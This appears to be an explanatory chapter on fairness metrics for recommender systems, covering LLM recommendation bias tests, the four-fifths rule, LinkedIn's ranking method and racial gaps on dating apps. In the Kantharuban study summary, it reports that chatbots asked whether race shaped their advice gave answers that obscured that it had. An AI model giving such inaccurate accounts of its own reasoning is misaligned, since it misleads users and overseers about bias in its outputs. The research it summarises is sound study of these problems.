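Choosing by gender achieves equal quality but fails independence as badly as possible. The 20 women who want to be engineers never see an engineering job. This doesn't show in the group average because just as many men want to be nurses and never see a nursing job. Showing everyone nursing jobs achieves independence but serves men badly. The coin toss meets both goals but is worse for most people than choosing by gender.

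Following each person's interests gives everyone what they want but also fails independence, even though the site never uses gender. *Beyond Personalization* (2019), a paper on recommendation with several stakeholders, distinguishes two versions of the requirement. Unconditional independence is the rule given above. Conditional independence applies only among users who are alike in some other respect, such as their interests, much as conditional demographic parity does among providers. Following interests passes the conditional version, because anyone who wants engineering sees engineering. Both versions remove the direct influence of gender, but only the unconditional one removes its indirect influence, such as its effect on which careers people become interested in.

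A metric's name does not always show which goal a study pursued. *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Boratto, Fenu and colleagues, 2022) uses "demographic parity" for a gap in recommendation quality between groups. *Post-Training Fairness Control* (Chen, Chen and Zhao, 2026) uses the same term for a gap in average predicted preference between groups, which measures independence.

Some measures of independence can also miss differences between groups. Boratto and colleagues use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest distance between two groups' distributions of predicted scores. If a team pools the scores for all items, this test can miss the worst case in the table. In that case, women have high scores for nursing and low ones for engineering, men have the reverse, and the two pooled distributions are identical. The team therefore has to compare the groups item by item.

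Equal quality has a different weakness, because a team can achieve it by making the better-served group's recommendations worse. Ekstrand and Pera point out that this is usually unnecessary, because good recommendations are not scarce in most domains. One listener's good playlist doesn't make another's worse. Dating and hiring are partial exceptions, because a popular dater can answer only so many messages and a vacancy usually goes to one applicant. Ekstrand and Pera recommend looking for the cause of the gap in quality. If a music service works badly for users in one region because it has poor information about their local songs, it should improve that information.

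### Personalisation or stereotype

Making recommendations independent of a customer's sex would be a strange goal for a clothes shop. Most customers would find it tiresome if the shop knew their sex and didn't start with clothes cut to fit them. If the shop guesses wrong, the customer notices at once and can go to another part of the shop. The shop should still adjust its recommendations for a woman who keeps buying men's shirts.

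Age and gender help predict musical taste, but a few days of listening history predict it much better. Using them for a new user is fairly harmless if their influence fades as the service collects data on what that person plays. If it doesn't fade, people will keep getting music typical of their group. Equal quality seems the better main goal for a music service, along with a check that listeners with unusual tastes for their age or gender aren't getting poor recommendations.

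Jobs are different because mistakes do more harm and are harder to notice. A woman who never sees an engineering vacancy can't tell it is missing. Her past clicks are also a less reliable guide to what she wants than a listener's, because they partly reflect which jobs she has seen and where she expects to be welcome. A job site therefore has good reason to require independence at least among people with similar qualifications and interests, and the law may require something close to it.

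It also matters whether the user has asked for the attribute to count. For *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues sent seven popular chatbots about 120,000 invented requests for advice on universities and neighbourhoods. Some requests stated the user's race, some hinted at it through dialect or through activities and organisations associated with a racial group, and some gave no sign of it.

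Users who wrote that they were Black were shown neighbourhoods with more Black residents, which may be what someone who mentions their race wants. But mentioning activities and organisations associated with a racial group also shifted the suggestions towards the user's apparent race, though less strongly, and dialect occasionally had the same effect. When only dialect differed, the chatbots stressed lenient admissions to Hispanic students and part-time work to Black students, although all the students had described the same worries about cost. When the researchers asked whether race had influenced the suggestions, the replies tended to obscure that it had.

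Personalisation could be crude even when a user had stated their race. Only 7.8 per cent of Black residents in the three test cities lived in the neighbourhoods that one model, Llama 3.1 70B, suggested to Black users.

Leaving race out did not make the suggestions neutral either. White users got similar suggestions whether or not they mentioned their race, while other users had to reveal theirs to get suggestions that matched it. Kantharuban and colleagues measured this match by the share of residents or students at the suggested places who were of the user's race, which does not measure what the user wanted. Still, the result suggests that recommendations made without any sensitive attribute may be the ones the majority would get.

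### Adding an attribute to the prompt

Independence is easier to test on a language model than on most recommenders, because a researcher can change one word of a request and leave the rest alone. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?*, introduced the usual form of the test, which they named FaiRLLM. It has four steps:

1. Ask for 20 songs as a fan of a particular singer, without mentioning any sensitive attribute. The result is the neutral list.
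2. Repeat the request with an attribute added, for instance as a "female fan" of the same singer.
3. Measure how similar each new list is to the neutral one.
4. Average the similarity over many singers for each value of the attribute, and compare the averages.

The simplest measure of similarity is the Jaccard index, the number of titles on both lists divided by the number of different titles on either. Two lists of 20 that share 13 titles score 13/27, or 0.48. The unfairness score is then

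SNSR = highest average similarity − lowest average similarity

where SNSR stands for "sensitive-to-neutral similarity range". A companion score, SNSV, is the standard deviation of the same averages.

Zhang and colleagues ran the test on ChatGPT with 500 singers, 500 film directors and eight attributes. For films, SNSR was 0.17 for race, 0.09 for gender and 0.03 for age. The figure for race means that adding one racial label left about 13 of the 20 films unchanged, while adding another left only about 10. The differences were smaller for music, where SNSR was highest for religion, at 0.055, and was 0.017 for race.

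SNSR uses the neutral list as the standard, so it measures closeness to the model's default assumptions. It can also miss large changes, because it depends only on the differences between the groups' similarity scores, not on how low those scores are. If every group's list has nothing in common with the neutral one, SNSR is zero, which is a perfect score.

This happened in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026), which tested three fairly small language models on news and job recommendation. The prompts suggested age indirectly, replacing "this user" with phrases such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen". For news, SNSR was at most 0.011 on the Jaccard measure. That score looks almost perfectly fair, but it was low only because nearly all the lists had changed completely. A team that uses SNSR should therefore also report the average similarity.

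Newer experiments measure the change directly. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models the same user histories and changed only a sentence about the user's gender, age or race. They scored the difference between the two recommendation lists from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), giving more weight to differences near the top. The table shows the average score over the six models.

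| Domain | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Books | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Games | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

In most cases, a single sentence changed much of the list. The order of the attributes also varied by domain, and race mattered most for films and books and least for games. But the models are far smaller than the best current ones, and free-text recommendations can change for reasons unrelated to identity. *FairEval* (2025), which adds personality types to the test, found that recommendations were highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt. A team can check for this by adding an irrelevant detail, such as that the user is left-handed, and seeing how much the list changes.

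Telling a model to be fair sometimes helps. In the experiments by Rotar and colleagues, such an instruction reduced one model's SNSV for age in job recommendation by 74 per cent, from 0.208 to 0.054. But all three versions of the instruction made another model's job lists less even across genders, raising SNSR from 0.06 to about 0.17 or 0.18. When the instruction named gender and the prompt referred to the user as "her", the news lists filled with stories about women's achievements and women's sport, which replaced one assumption about what women want to read with another.

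Removing the attribute inside the model can also fail. Lu and colleagues suppressed the signal that represented gender in one model's internal calculations. The internal difference between the "woman" and "man" versions fell almost eightfold, but the difference between the film lists rose from 0.36 to 0.76.

### When a changed list is what the user wants

These tests all treat a change in the list as a bad sign. In their June 2026 survey, *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, Ma, Chen and colleagues object that lists may differ because people's preferences do. In the job test by Rotar and colleagues, for example, a college student and a parent of young children may well want different jobs, so some of the difference that the test counts as bias could be good advice.

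Preference-aligned tests answer this objection by comparing both lists with what the user actually likes. *CFaiRLLM* (2024) and *A Normative Framework for Benchmarking Consumer Fairness* (2024) both take this approach. In its simplest form, the calculation is

change in benefit = match between preferences and the list with the attribute − match between preferences and the neutral list

Suppose a woman likes four of the ten films recommended in response to a neutral prompt. When the prompt mentions her gender, seven of the films change, and she likes five of the ten on the new list. The original test would count this as a large shift, while a preference-aligned test would count it as a small gain. Under the preference-aligned test, the system is unfair if mentioning the attribute helps some groups and harms others.

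These tests are better evidence about users' welfare if the record of users' preferences is good, as it often is for films. For jobs, the record is usually past applications, which have the same weakness as past clicks. If a site has always shown women fewer engineering jobs, a list that continues the pattern will match their past applications well.

Lu and colleagues also measured how well each list matched the genres in a user's history. The average gap between the two versions of a prompt ranged from 0.03 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they ignored the direction of each gap, so these figures can't show whether any group was consistently worse off.

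At least some stereotyped suggestions are probably mistakes rather than reflections of users' real preferences, because reducing them does not always make recommendations worse. *FAIDER* (November 2026) reports a method that makes a language model's choice of items depend less on the user's attributes. Over two datasets and two models, it reduced the difference between lists by 20 to 45 per cent compared with an earlier correction, and was more accurate. Compared with the uncorrected model, it found slightly more of the items users liked in some tests and fewer in others. These gains are too small to show that most of the stereotyped suggestions were mistakes.

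Ma and colleagues list several gaps in the evidence. Many studies report only one run of a model, even though its output varies between runs. Most use artificial prompts in English. Few follow a conversation over several turns, where an early assumption about the user could affect everything after it.

### When users accept the skewed list

Users may prefer recommendations that follow gender stereotypes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, built two systems that suggested college majors based on people's interests. The first learned separately from women's and men's choices and suggested computer science only to men. The second removed the average difference between women and men from its representation of each user and suggested computer science to both at similar rates.

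The researchers assigned 202 students at an American university to one system or the other and asked whether they would consider each of three suggested majors. A yes counted as 1, "I don't know" as 0.5 and a no as 0. The gender-aware system scored 0.372 on average and the corrected one 0.279, a statistically significant difference. Students were least willing to consider majors they saw as dominated by the other sex, although very few said they approved of gender stereotypes.

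The result has other possible explanations. The researchers also removed from the corrected system a term that favoured popular majors, so students may have rejected some of its suggestions because they were obscure. More than 80 per cent of the students had already settled on a major. Those choices probably followed gender lines to some extent, so the gender-aware system had a better chance of suggesting what a student was already studying. No student saw both lists, so nobody chose the skewed one over the corrected one.

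A cleaner experiment might well find the same preference, because the avoidance of majors dominated by the other sex fits earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite. That result still would not show that the skewed system was fairer. As they note, even an unbiased student may avoid a field where she expects to face discrimination. A career site should not overrule her choice, but independence is meant to ensure that she sees the option, which the site can do even if she turns it down. A team therefore shouldn't judge a fairness correction by acceptance rates alone, because a correction that shows people unfamiliar options will often lower those rates.

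### Corrections that work in one setting and not in another

Researchers have proposed many methods for making recommenders fairer to users, but they usually test each one under conditions of their own choosing. Boratto and colleagues found 15 such methods in leading journals and conferences but could get only eight to run. They tested those eight under the same conditions, on a film dataset with 6,040 users and a music dataset with 268. Only a few of the methods substantially reduced unfairness, and those rarely improved both equal quality and independence. The original system did not always serve the smaller group worse.

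The follow-up paper *Consumer Fairness Benchmark in Recommendation* (Boratto, Fenu and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the methods on eight properties, using the same two datasets.

| Property | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Can the method run with many kinds of recommender? | Methods that change only the training data have the most potential |
| Coherence | Does it help the worse-off group without reversing the gap? | One method put men ahead where women had been ahead |
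| Consistency | Does it work for every dataset and grouping? | Only one method did |
| Data robustness | Does it cope with very uneven data? | Targeting a cause of unfairness, such as popularity bias, looked promising |
| Reproducibility | Can others run the code? | Two of eight papers failed |
| Scalability | Can it handle many more users and items? | Two methods would need unmanageable time and memory |
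| Trade-off management | Does it preserve the quality of recommendations? | Balancing the groups in the training data did best |
| Transferability | Does it work on models it was not designed for? | Neither of the two methods tested did well |

Only one method, a form of reranking, worked consistently, but it transferred poorly to other models and was one of two that would become unmanageable on larger datasets. Under the conditions that the original researchers had used, no method was consistent. These results cover only films and music, and a gap measured on 268 listeners could change considerably with a different sample. A job site therefore can't assume that the reranking method would suit it, and would have to repeat the comparison with its own users and fairness goal.

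## What happens when a metric moves to another domain

A fairness metric can fail in a new domain without anyone noticing, because its formula still produces a number when its assumptions no longer hold. A team can usually tell when a fairness correction fails on new data, because the gap it was meant to close is still there. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "portability trap" for the mistake of taking a solution designed for one social context and using it in another without understanding what the move changes.

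"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" traces the portability trap, the mistake of assuming that a fairness tool built for one setting will work in another, partly to how programmers are trained. Computer scientists admire code that runs anywhere, and they sort machine-learning problems by type of task. Predicting who will default on a loan and predicting who will be a bad employee are both yes-or-no classification, so the same fairness module seems to suit both. The paper compares this to a case from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, in which light bulbs and generators developed in France failed in West Africa. The engineers had assumed different electrical sockets from the ones used there, and had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the power.

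Fairness metrics also rest on assumptions. Selbst and colleagues mention two common ones: that the data reflect the relevant facts closely enough, and that groups are broadly similar in the qualities the task requires. Exposure in proportion to relevance depends on the first assumption, and demographic parity often depends on the second. Either assumption could hold for software engineers and fail for nurses, so a metric can lose its meaning even within a single domain. Standard techniques for adapting a model to new data help little, because they treat a new context as a statistical shift and cannot represent a change in what an outcome means to people.

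Selbst and colleagues argue that making fairness code portable will almost always defeat its purpose. That claim seems too strong for metrics. A count of how often each group appears in the top ten is as accurate on a dating app as on a job site, although a team may not be able to draw the same conclusion from it.

Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a metric measures what it is meant to measure. Smith and Beattie say a team should establish that a plausible metric exists, that it captures the concern the team started with, that it is comparable to existing metrics, and that it adds something to them. They also point out that much advice on choosing metrics comes from work on yes-or-no decisions such as loans, which recommendation rarely resembles.

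### What has to stay the same

Many provider metrics compare exposure with relevance, so a team first has to ask what relevance stands for. In hiring, it is supposed to stand for the ability to do the job. The software may have learned its estimates from recruiters' clicks, but an employer can later check them against how well its hires performed. In music, relevance stands for taste, and no later check could show that a listener was wrong to like a song. In dating, relevance also stands for taste, but the taste is for people and may include racial prejudice.

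This affects the moral argument for letting relevance decide exposure. Ekstrand and colleagues borrow four principles of fair distribution from research on welfare. A person may deserve a share because of a prior right to it, as compensation for higher costs, as a reward for contributing, or because they can make the best use of the good. Ekstrand and colleagues call the last principle "fitness" and think most recommenders follow it, because they show items to the people likely to benefit.

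A hiring team can appeal to reward as well as fitness, because skill usually takes effort. A dating team can't say that a member with few Likes has contributed less and so deserves less attention. Fitness does give the dating team a reason to show users people they will like, but the reason is that it benefits those users. If two members pay the same subscription, the principle of prior rights may support giving them similar exposure.

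Nearly every metric is also based on the assumption that more exposure is better for the provider. That is generally true for musicians, except when listeners skip the song immediately. But job candidates gain little from appearing in searches for work they would refuse, and those who already have a job may not want their employer to find their profile. On a dating app, exposure to the wrong people can bring unwanted messages or harassment, so a team that counts every view as a benefit could raise a group's score while making its members' experience worse.

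Musicians can serve any number of listeners, but daters and job candidates can respond to only a limited amount of interest. Suppose two groups on a dating app have ten members each. In group A, two members receive 100 Likes a week each and the other eight receive five each. In group B, every member receives 12. Group A averages 24 Likes, twice as many as group B. But if nobody can respond to more than 15 Likes a week, group A averages only seven usable Likes, and group B is better off. A metric that averages attention without capping it would therefore show the wrong group as disadvantaged.

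The pool of people compared also has to make sense in the new domain. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, give the example of checking whether women are disadvantaged when Brooklyn hires firefighters. An analyst could compare the firefighters with the population of Brooklyn, which they serve, or with that of New York City, where they come from. Some American claimants have lost their cases because they chose too broad a population.

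If a team measures exposure on a dating app only among members who meet a user's stated criteria, a race filter may already have removed the people the team wanted to check. Comparing music artists within each genre can cause a similar problem. If a service files similar songs under R&B when the singer is Black and under pop when the singer is white, the comparison will hide part of any racial gap.

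Finally, the metric has to match how people browse the list. In the example of the six dating profiles, group B got 0.60 of group A's average exposure with the usual position discount and 0.21 with a steeper one. If users see one profile at a time and have a 95 per cent chance of going on to the next, the ratio for the same list is 0.89. Some metrics instead assume that the user stops after finding something good. That may be true of a recruiter who needs one more candidate for a shortlist, but people on dating apps often keep browsing after a Like.

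*Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2020) notes that several metrics let a team choose the discount, while others fix it in the formula. Metrics with a fixed discount are harder to move to another domain because a team can't adjust them to how its own users browse.

### The four-fifths rule

A metric also needs a threshold, and the best-known one comes from American hiring guidance. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treated it as evidence of adverse impact if the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer hired 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the ratio of the two rates would be 0.70, and a regulator would probably look more closely.

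Watkins and Chen trace the four-fifths rule to Californian guidance of 1972. They found no official reason for choosing 80 per cent, but one account describes it as a compromise between a group that wanted 70 and a group that wanted 90. The drafters preferred a statistical test, but the state's enforcement staff could not have carried one out. Federal agencies adopted the rule in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection, when the EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to find the serious ones. In the official questions and answers on the guidelines, the agencies describe it as a rule of thumb rather than a legal definition.

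A ratio below 0.80 was therefore only a reason to investigate, and the employer could still justify the practice. A ratio above 0.80 did not guarantee that the practice was lawful. In EEOC v. Schuster (2021), a federal court held that satisfying the rule was not enough to defeat a claim when statistical tests showed a disparity. The EEOC has since planned to rescind its part of the guidelines, so the rule's future in hiring is in doubt.

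The rule reached software through a 2015 computer-science paper, *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, which turned it into a general formula. A dataset has "disparate impact" if

Pr(yes | minority group) ÷ Pr(yes | majority group) ≤ 0.8

Watkins and Chen list how the formula differs from the guidance. The guidance covered employment decisions and named race, sex and ethnic group, while the formula applies to any favourable outcome and any attribute with two values. The formula defines a violation, whereas the guidance described evidence for an agency to weigh. The formula also uses the majority group as the basis for comparison, instead of the group with the highest rate. If an employer selects 40 per cent of the majority and 60 per cent of a minority, the original rule would flag the majority's ratio of 0.67, but the formula gives 1.5, which indicates no violation.

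Fairness toolkits, software packages for testing models, then spread the threshold further. Watkins and Chen surveyed seven in February 2022, and six suggested 80 per cent. Aequitas also applied a range of 80 to 125 per cent to other measures, including false positive rates. IBM's AI Fairness 360 used an equivalent range in a tutorial on medical spending, and a commercial product used 80 per cent for mortgages. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold and warned users about portability traps. Watkins and Chen found one data scientist who, after finding no threshold in Fairlearn, used IBM's.

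The four toolkits with public download figures had been downloaded more than 600,000 times in total, though this doesn't show how many people relied on the threshold. Watkins and Chen admit that they have no data on its effects and cannot easily show that the 2015 paper caused the spread. That paper gives convenience of notation as its only reason for choosing the value.

Even for yes-or-no decisions, the threshold is a poor test because it doesn't account for the number of people involved. If an employer hires three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 0.75, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If a large employer hires 4,250 of 10,000 women and 5,000 of 10,000 men, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though the ratio is higher, at 0.85. The result also depends on which outcome the team counts. When 96 per cent of one group and 99 per cent of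 another pass a test, the ratio of pass rates is 0.97, but the first group fails four times as often.

Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, call the four-fifths rule a crude test and expect it to flag some harmless practices and miss others that deserve scrutiny. They see further problems when developers train a model to meet such a ratio, because people can game a target. For example, a firm could raise women's interview rate by inviting women it does not intend to hire.

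The threshold makes even less sense for exposure in short lists. The six profiles, three from each group, can reach an exposure ratio of 0.80 only if the group with the first place also has two of the bottom three. If the app ordered them at random, the list would fail seven times in ten. A list of six that alternates between the groups scores 0.75 and fails, while an alternating list of 20 scores 0.86 and passes. A team that applied four-fifths to every list would hold short lists to a much stricter standard than long ones, for no moral reason.

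### Reading 0.60 in hiring, dating and music

Suppose the six profiles belong to job candidates, and relevance is the estimated chance that a recruiter contacts them. A ratio of 0.60 in one list is very weak evidence of anything, because a random order would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, a fifth of the time. If the ratio stayed at 0.60 over thousands of searches, chance would no longer explain it, but a difference in qualifications still might. The team would need to know whether the gap in relevance, 0.30 against 0.18, matched a gap in ability. It could ask reviewers to rate the same applications with names and photos removed, or compare the relevance scores with later performance at work. If equally able candidates from group B still got much less exposure, that would be strong evidence of unfairness, and in many places of unlawful discrimination.

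On a dating app, the team could confirm that the relevance estimates were correct and still not know whether the exposure gap was fair. Group B's mean relevance is also 0.60 of group A's, so the gap may follow users' average preferences. To test whether the app's ranking adds a disadvantage of its own, the team could show some users the profiles in random order and record whom they Like. If some users Like members of both groups equally often but still see mostly group A in the normal ranking, it does. The team should also count only views from people whom the member being viewed might accept.

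If the app added nothing, the ratio would describe its users' preferences. People would still disagree about whether it is wrong for a company to act on a racial preference or wrong to interfere with one, and measuring exposure more precisely can't settle that.

A single listener's list of songs reflects that listener's taste, so the team has to combine lists from many listeners. A ratio of 0.60 per artist could then arise because group B includes many hobbyists who each uploaded one track. Anyone can easily join most music catalogues, whereas people in a hiring pool have usually met some requirement, so an average over the whole catalogue is less informative. The team could get better evidence by playing songs by both groups to randomly chosen listeners who don't know the artists. If the listeners saved both groups' songs equally often, past exposure would probably explain the gap better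 than quality or taste.

### LinkedIn's representative ranking

LinkedIn's fairness method is a useful test of what can move to another domain, because the company's engineers built it specifically for hiring. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi described it in their 2019 paper on LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters. The target is for each list to have the same gender mix as the candidates who fit the recruiter's search.

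The method then sets a minimum for every point in the list:

minimum number from a group in the top k = target share × k, rounded down

The software fills the list from the top, generally taking the highest-scoring candidate left. When a group is about to fall below its minimum, the software takes that group's best remaining candidate instead. A metric called skew is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the top k candidates to its target share, so zero means an exact match and a negative value means the group has too few candidates in the top k.

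The results for the six profiles depend on the target. With a target of 40 per cent for group B, the list needs at least one group B profile in the top three and two in the top five, and it has them. Raising the target to 50 per cent requires at least one in the top two, which the list lacks. Group B makes up 25 per cent of the top four, so the skew at that rank is −0.47 against the 40 per cent target and −0.69 against the 50 per cent target.

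In a live experiment, the method nearly tripled the number of searches with representative results without affecting LinkedIn's business measures, and the company extended it to all users of the tool. This is better evidence than a simulation, but it concerns who appeared in the results and doesn't show whether more women got jobs.

The counting rule could work on almost any ordered list, because it needs only group labels and a target. It checks every point in the list, so it doesn't require a numerical discount for position. The target is harder to transfer. LinkedIn bases its target on a recruiter's explicit search, which gives "qualified" a fairly clear meaning if the criteria are fair. A music service has no such search when it fills a home page. It could set the target to the share of women among artists in the genres a listener plays, but it would then have to justify using those genres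 as the comparison.

On a dating app, the target could be the racial mix of members who meet a user's criteria for age and distance. The software would then sometimes rank a profile higher because of the member's race, which may carry legal risk in the US. The method also does not account for whether recommended members would accept the user, so it could fill a quota with matches that have no chance of success.

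LinkedIn's finding that business measures did not change is the one least likely to hold in other domains. Men and women who already meet a recruiter's criteria may have similar scores, so ranking them for fairness would make results only slightly worse for users. A team that recommends dates or music would have to run its own experiment.

### When metrics disagree

Two metrics meant to measure the same kind of fairness should mostly agree about which system is fairer. Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner noted in 2021 that researchers did not know whether even the basic parity metrics measured the same thing.

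Raj and Ekstrand compared metrics on four sets of results. One came from four algorithms that recommended books to 5,000 Goodreads users, with women as the protected group of authors. The other three came from research competitions on academic search, in which 14, 23 and 5 systems ranked papers, and the groups were based on the level of economic development associated with the authors. For each set, they ordered the systems from least to most fair by each metric and compared the orders.

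Raj and Ekstrand found no clear consensus among the metrics. Metrics that agreed on one data set often disagreed on another, so a team can't assume that two metrics are interchangeable because they agreed elsewhere. The two that agreed most consistently were expected exposure loss, which compares exposure with that of an ideal ranking, and a metric of distance from equal shares. The book test compared only four algorithms, so one change in their order can greatly alter the agreement between two metrics. Raj and Ekstrand also say they don't know which design choices caused the disagreements.

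Raj and Ekstrand left out one family of metrics, which checks the group mix at successive points in the list, because it had so much trouble with missing labels. It treats any list with fewer than ten labelled items as perfectly fair. Metrics based on ratios become infinite or undefined when a list contains nobody from the group in the denominator. Such lists may be rare in a large hiring pool where both groups are common, but a dating app that personalises heavily could produce them every day. Raj and Ekstrand therefore prefer metrics based on differences, which also work with more than two groups and with people who belong partly to several.

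Missing relevance data also cause problems. The simplest approach is to treat unjudged items as irrelevant, which Raj and Ekstrand call biased. On a music service, this would treat a song that nobody has heard as one that nobody wants, so hiding it would count as fair under the metric.

In *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?*, Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2024) tested nine measures meant to capture fairness and relevance in a single score. They applied the measures to four recommenders, each with and without a fairness correction, on data about music, beauty products, videos and films. The measures concern individual items, so they don't compare groups.

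One of them, "item better-off", is the percentage of items that, compared with a random ranking, get at least 10 per cent more attention from users who find them relevant. The table shows how closely it agreed with a standard measure of relevance and with the Gini index, which measures how evenly items share exposure. A score of 1 means that the two measures being compared put the eight systems in the same order, and −1 means opposite orders.

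| Data | Agreement with relevance | Agreement with even exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Music | −0.57 | 0.79 |
| Beauty products | 0.77 | 0 |
| Videos | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Films | −0.21 | 1.00 |

A team using this measure on film data would choose the system with the most even exposure, but on beauty-product data it would tend to choose the one with the most relevant recommendations. The formula is the same, so anyone who learned from the film data what a good score means would misread the beauty-product scores.

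The nine measures also gave conflicting results. On the film data, one score was close to the most unfair possible, another was about a quarter as high, and a third was close to perfectly fair. Rampisela and colleagues then built an artificial case with 1,000 users and 10,000 items. At first every user saw the same ten items, which were relevant to only one user. Step by step, they replaced these with items that were relevant to each user and shown to nobody else. Measures of relevance or fairness alone moved across their whole range from 0 to 1. Five of the joint measures never rose above 0.0015, where 0 is perfect, so even the starting lists scored as almost ideal.

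This is partly because several of these measures average over the whole catalogue. One of them averages the squared difference between each item's actual and ideal exposure. A song that nobody wants and the system never recommends has a difference of zero, so adding it lowers the average. If a service doubled its catalogue with such songs, its unfairness score would halve, although no listener or artist would notice any difference. A score from a catalogue of millions therefore can't serve as a standard for a dating app with a few thousand members nearby.

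Rampisela's doctoral thesis finds similar defects in measures that ignore relevance. Some can't be calculated for certain data, and one treats an item recommended once the same as an item recommended constantly. Another counts the items that receive at least an equal share of the recommendations, rounded down to a whole number. Suppose a service recommends ten songs to each of 50,000 listeners from a catalogue of a million. An equal share is half a recommendation, which rounds down to zero, so every song counts as fairly treated, including those the service never shows. The same measure could work well for a job board with many users and few vacancies.

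These comparisons show that a metric's behaviour can change with the data even when the goal stays the same. None of them used data from hiring or dating platforms, so they leave open how badly a given metric would behave there.

### A checklist for reusing a metric

Before a team adopts a metric from another domain, it should be able to answer these questions in writing:

1. **What does relevance stand for here?** If the team can't check it against anything except users' past choices, it shouldn't use relevance alone to justify a gap.
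2. **Who benefits from more exposure?** The metric should leave out attention that providers don't want.
3. **How much attention can one provider use?** If there is a limit, the team should cap what it counts.
4. **Who is in the comparison pool?** The team should also check whom earlier filters have removed.
5. **How do users go through the list?** The team should estimate the position discount from its own users.
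6. **What would the best, worst and random lists score?** A pass mark means little until the team knows this range for lists of the length it uses.
7. **When does the formula break?** The team should try it on lists with a missing group, on unlabelled people and on a larger catalogue.
8. **Does another metric for the same goal agree?** If it puts the team's systems in a different order, the team should find out why before choosing between them.

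## Race in dating recommendations

When a dating app gives one racial group less exposure than another, the gap may only reflect its users' preferences. To decide whether anyone has been wronged, a team needs to know how strong those preferences are and what its software does with them.

### What daters do and say

Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010) studied whom users of an American dating site viewed and contacted, while Potârcă and Mills (2015) compared the stated preferences of online daters in nine European countries. In both studies, people tended to prefer their own ethnic group, as de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius report in their analysis of the Breeze case. Potârcă and Mills also found a hierarchy in preferences for other groups, with dark-skinned daters more likely to prefer light-skinned people than to prefer members of other minorities.

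In *Not Just a Preference*, Ma and Gajos (2022) used invented dating profiles because real ones differ in more than race. They analysed the choices of 1,907 volunteers on a simulated dating site, where each person judged five Black, five white and five Asian profiles. They used computer-generated faces that other people had rated about equally attractive, and paired each Black profile with a white one that matched the volunteer's stated preferences equally well. A pair scored 1 if the volunteer Liked only the white profile, −1 if they Liked only the Black one, and 0 if they treated both the same.

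Among volunteers who used ordinary swiping layouts, those who said afterwards that race had not been an important factor averaged 0.043, a small but statistically significant bias against Black profiles. They Liked 62 per cent of white profiles and 58 per cent of Black ones. (Ma and Gajos also report that these volunteers chose only the white profile in 25 per cent of pairs and only the Black one in 15 per cent. That would imply a bias of 0.10, but 0.043 fits the rest of the data better.) Men averaged 0.09 and women zero. Volunteers who said that race did matter averaged 0.23.

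Ma and Gajos attribute the bias among people who denied it to implicit attitudes, which people act on without noticing. But the volunteers were asked about race only after they had made their choices, so some may have been unwilling to admit a preference. Either way, an app can't rely on what users say about race to learn how they choose. The size of the effect on a real app is less certain, since more than half of the volunteers had never used a dating site and the choices didn't lead to dates.

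### How a ranking turns preferences into exposure

Suppose an app has 900 white members and 100 Black members. Everyone Likes 30 per cent of the profiles they see from their own group and 20 per cent of those from the other group. If the app shows profiles at random, 29 per cent of viewers will Like a white profile and 21 per cent will Like a Black one. Both groups prefer their own members equally, but each Black member gets only 0.72 times as many Likes as a white member because most viewers are white.

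The gap in matches is wider because both people have to agree. If they decide independently, the chance of a match is 9 per cent for two members of the same group and 4 per cent for a mixed pair. An average Black member would match with 4.5 per cent of the people on the app and an average white member with 8.5 per cent, a ratio of 0.53.

The app can widen or remove the gap in Likes, depending on how it chooses which profiles to show.

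| How the app chooses | Black members' exposure, relative to white members' | Black members' Likes, relative to white members' |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| In proportion to the share of viewers who Like a profile | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| In proportion to the number of past Likes, after two updates | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Own group only | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the second row, the app reproduces the gap in Likes as a gap in exposure, so the same preference counts twice. In the third row, the app counts Likes without adjusting for how many people saw each profile. Black members get fewer Likes partly because the app has shown them less, and this feedback loop widens the gap with each update. An app that showed only the few profiles with the highest average scores could exclude Black members altogether.

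The last row looks perfectly fair on both measures, but white and Black members never see each other. Ma and Gajos cite a report that the app Coffee Meets Bagel kept recommending people of a user's own race even when the user had stated no preference. Apryl Williams, who wrote a book on race and dating apps, told the Mozilla Foundation that many users of colour suspect that apps show them only to certain types of people. A team that checked only average exposure would miss this kind of separation.

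A dating recommender can reproduce racial bias without data on race. If many white users have passed over Black profiles, collaborative filtering may stop showing such profiles to a new white user whose first few Likes resemble theirs, before she has made any choice about race. Ma and Gajos think biased swipes probably feed into recommendations this way, though their experiment did not include a recommender.

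### Whether an app should interfere

Hardly anyone in this debate wants the law to regulate whom people date. Emens (2009), in *Intimate Discrimination*, calls legal regulation of individual choices "woefully misguided", partly because choosing a partner by race, sex or disability can be good, bad or neutral depending on context. She also points out that most people choose partners by sex and wouldn't claim otherwise. An objection to racial preference therefore can't be based on the idea that desire should ignore all group traits.

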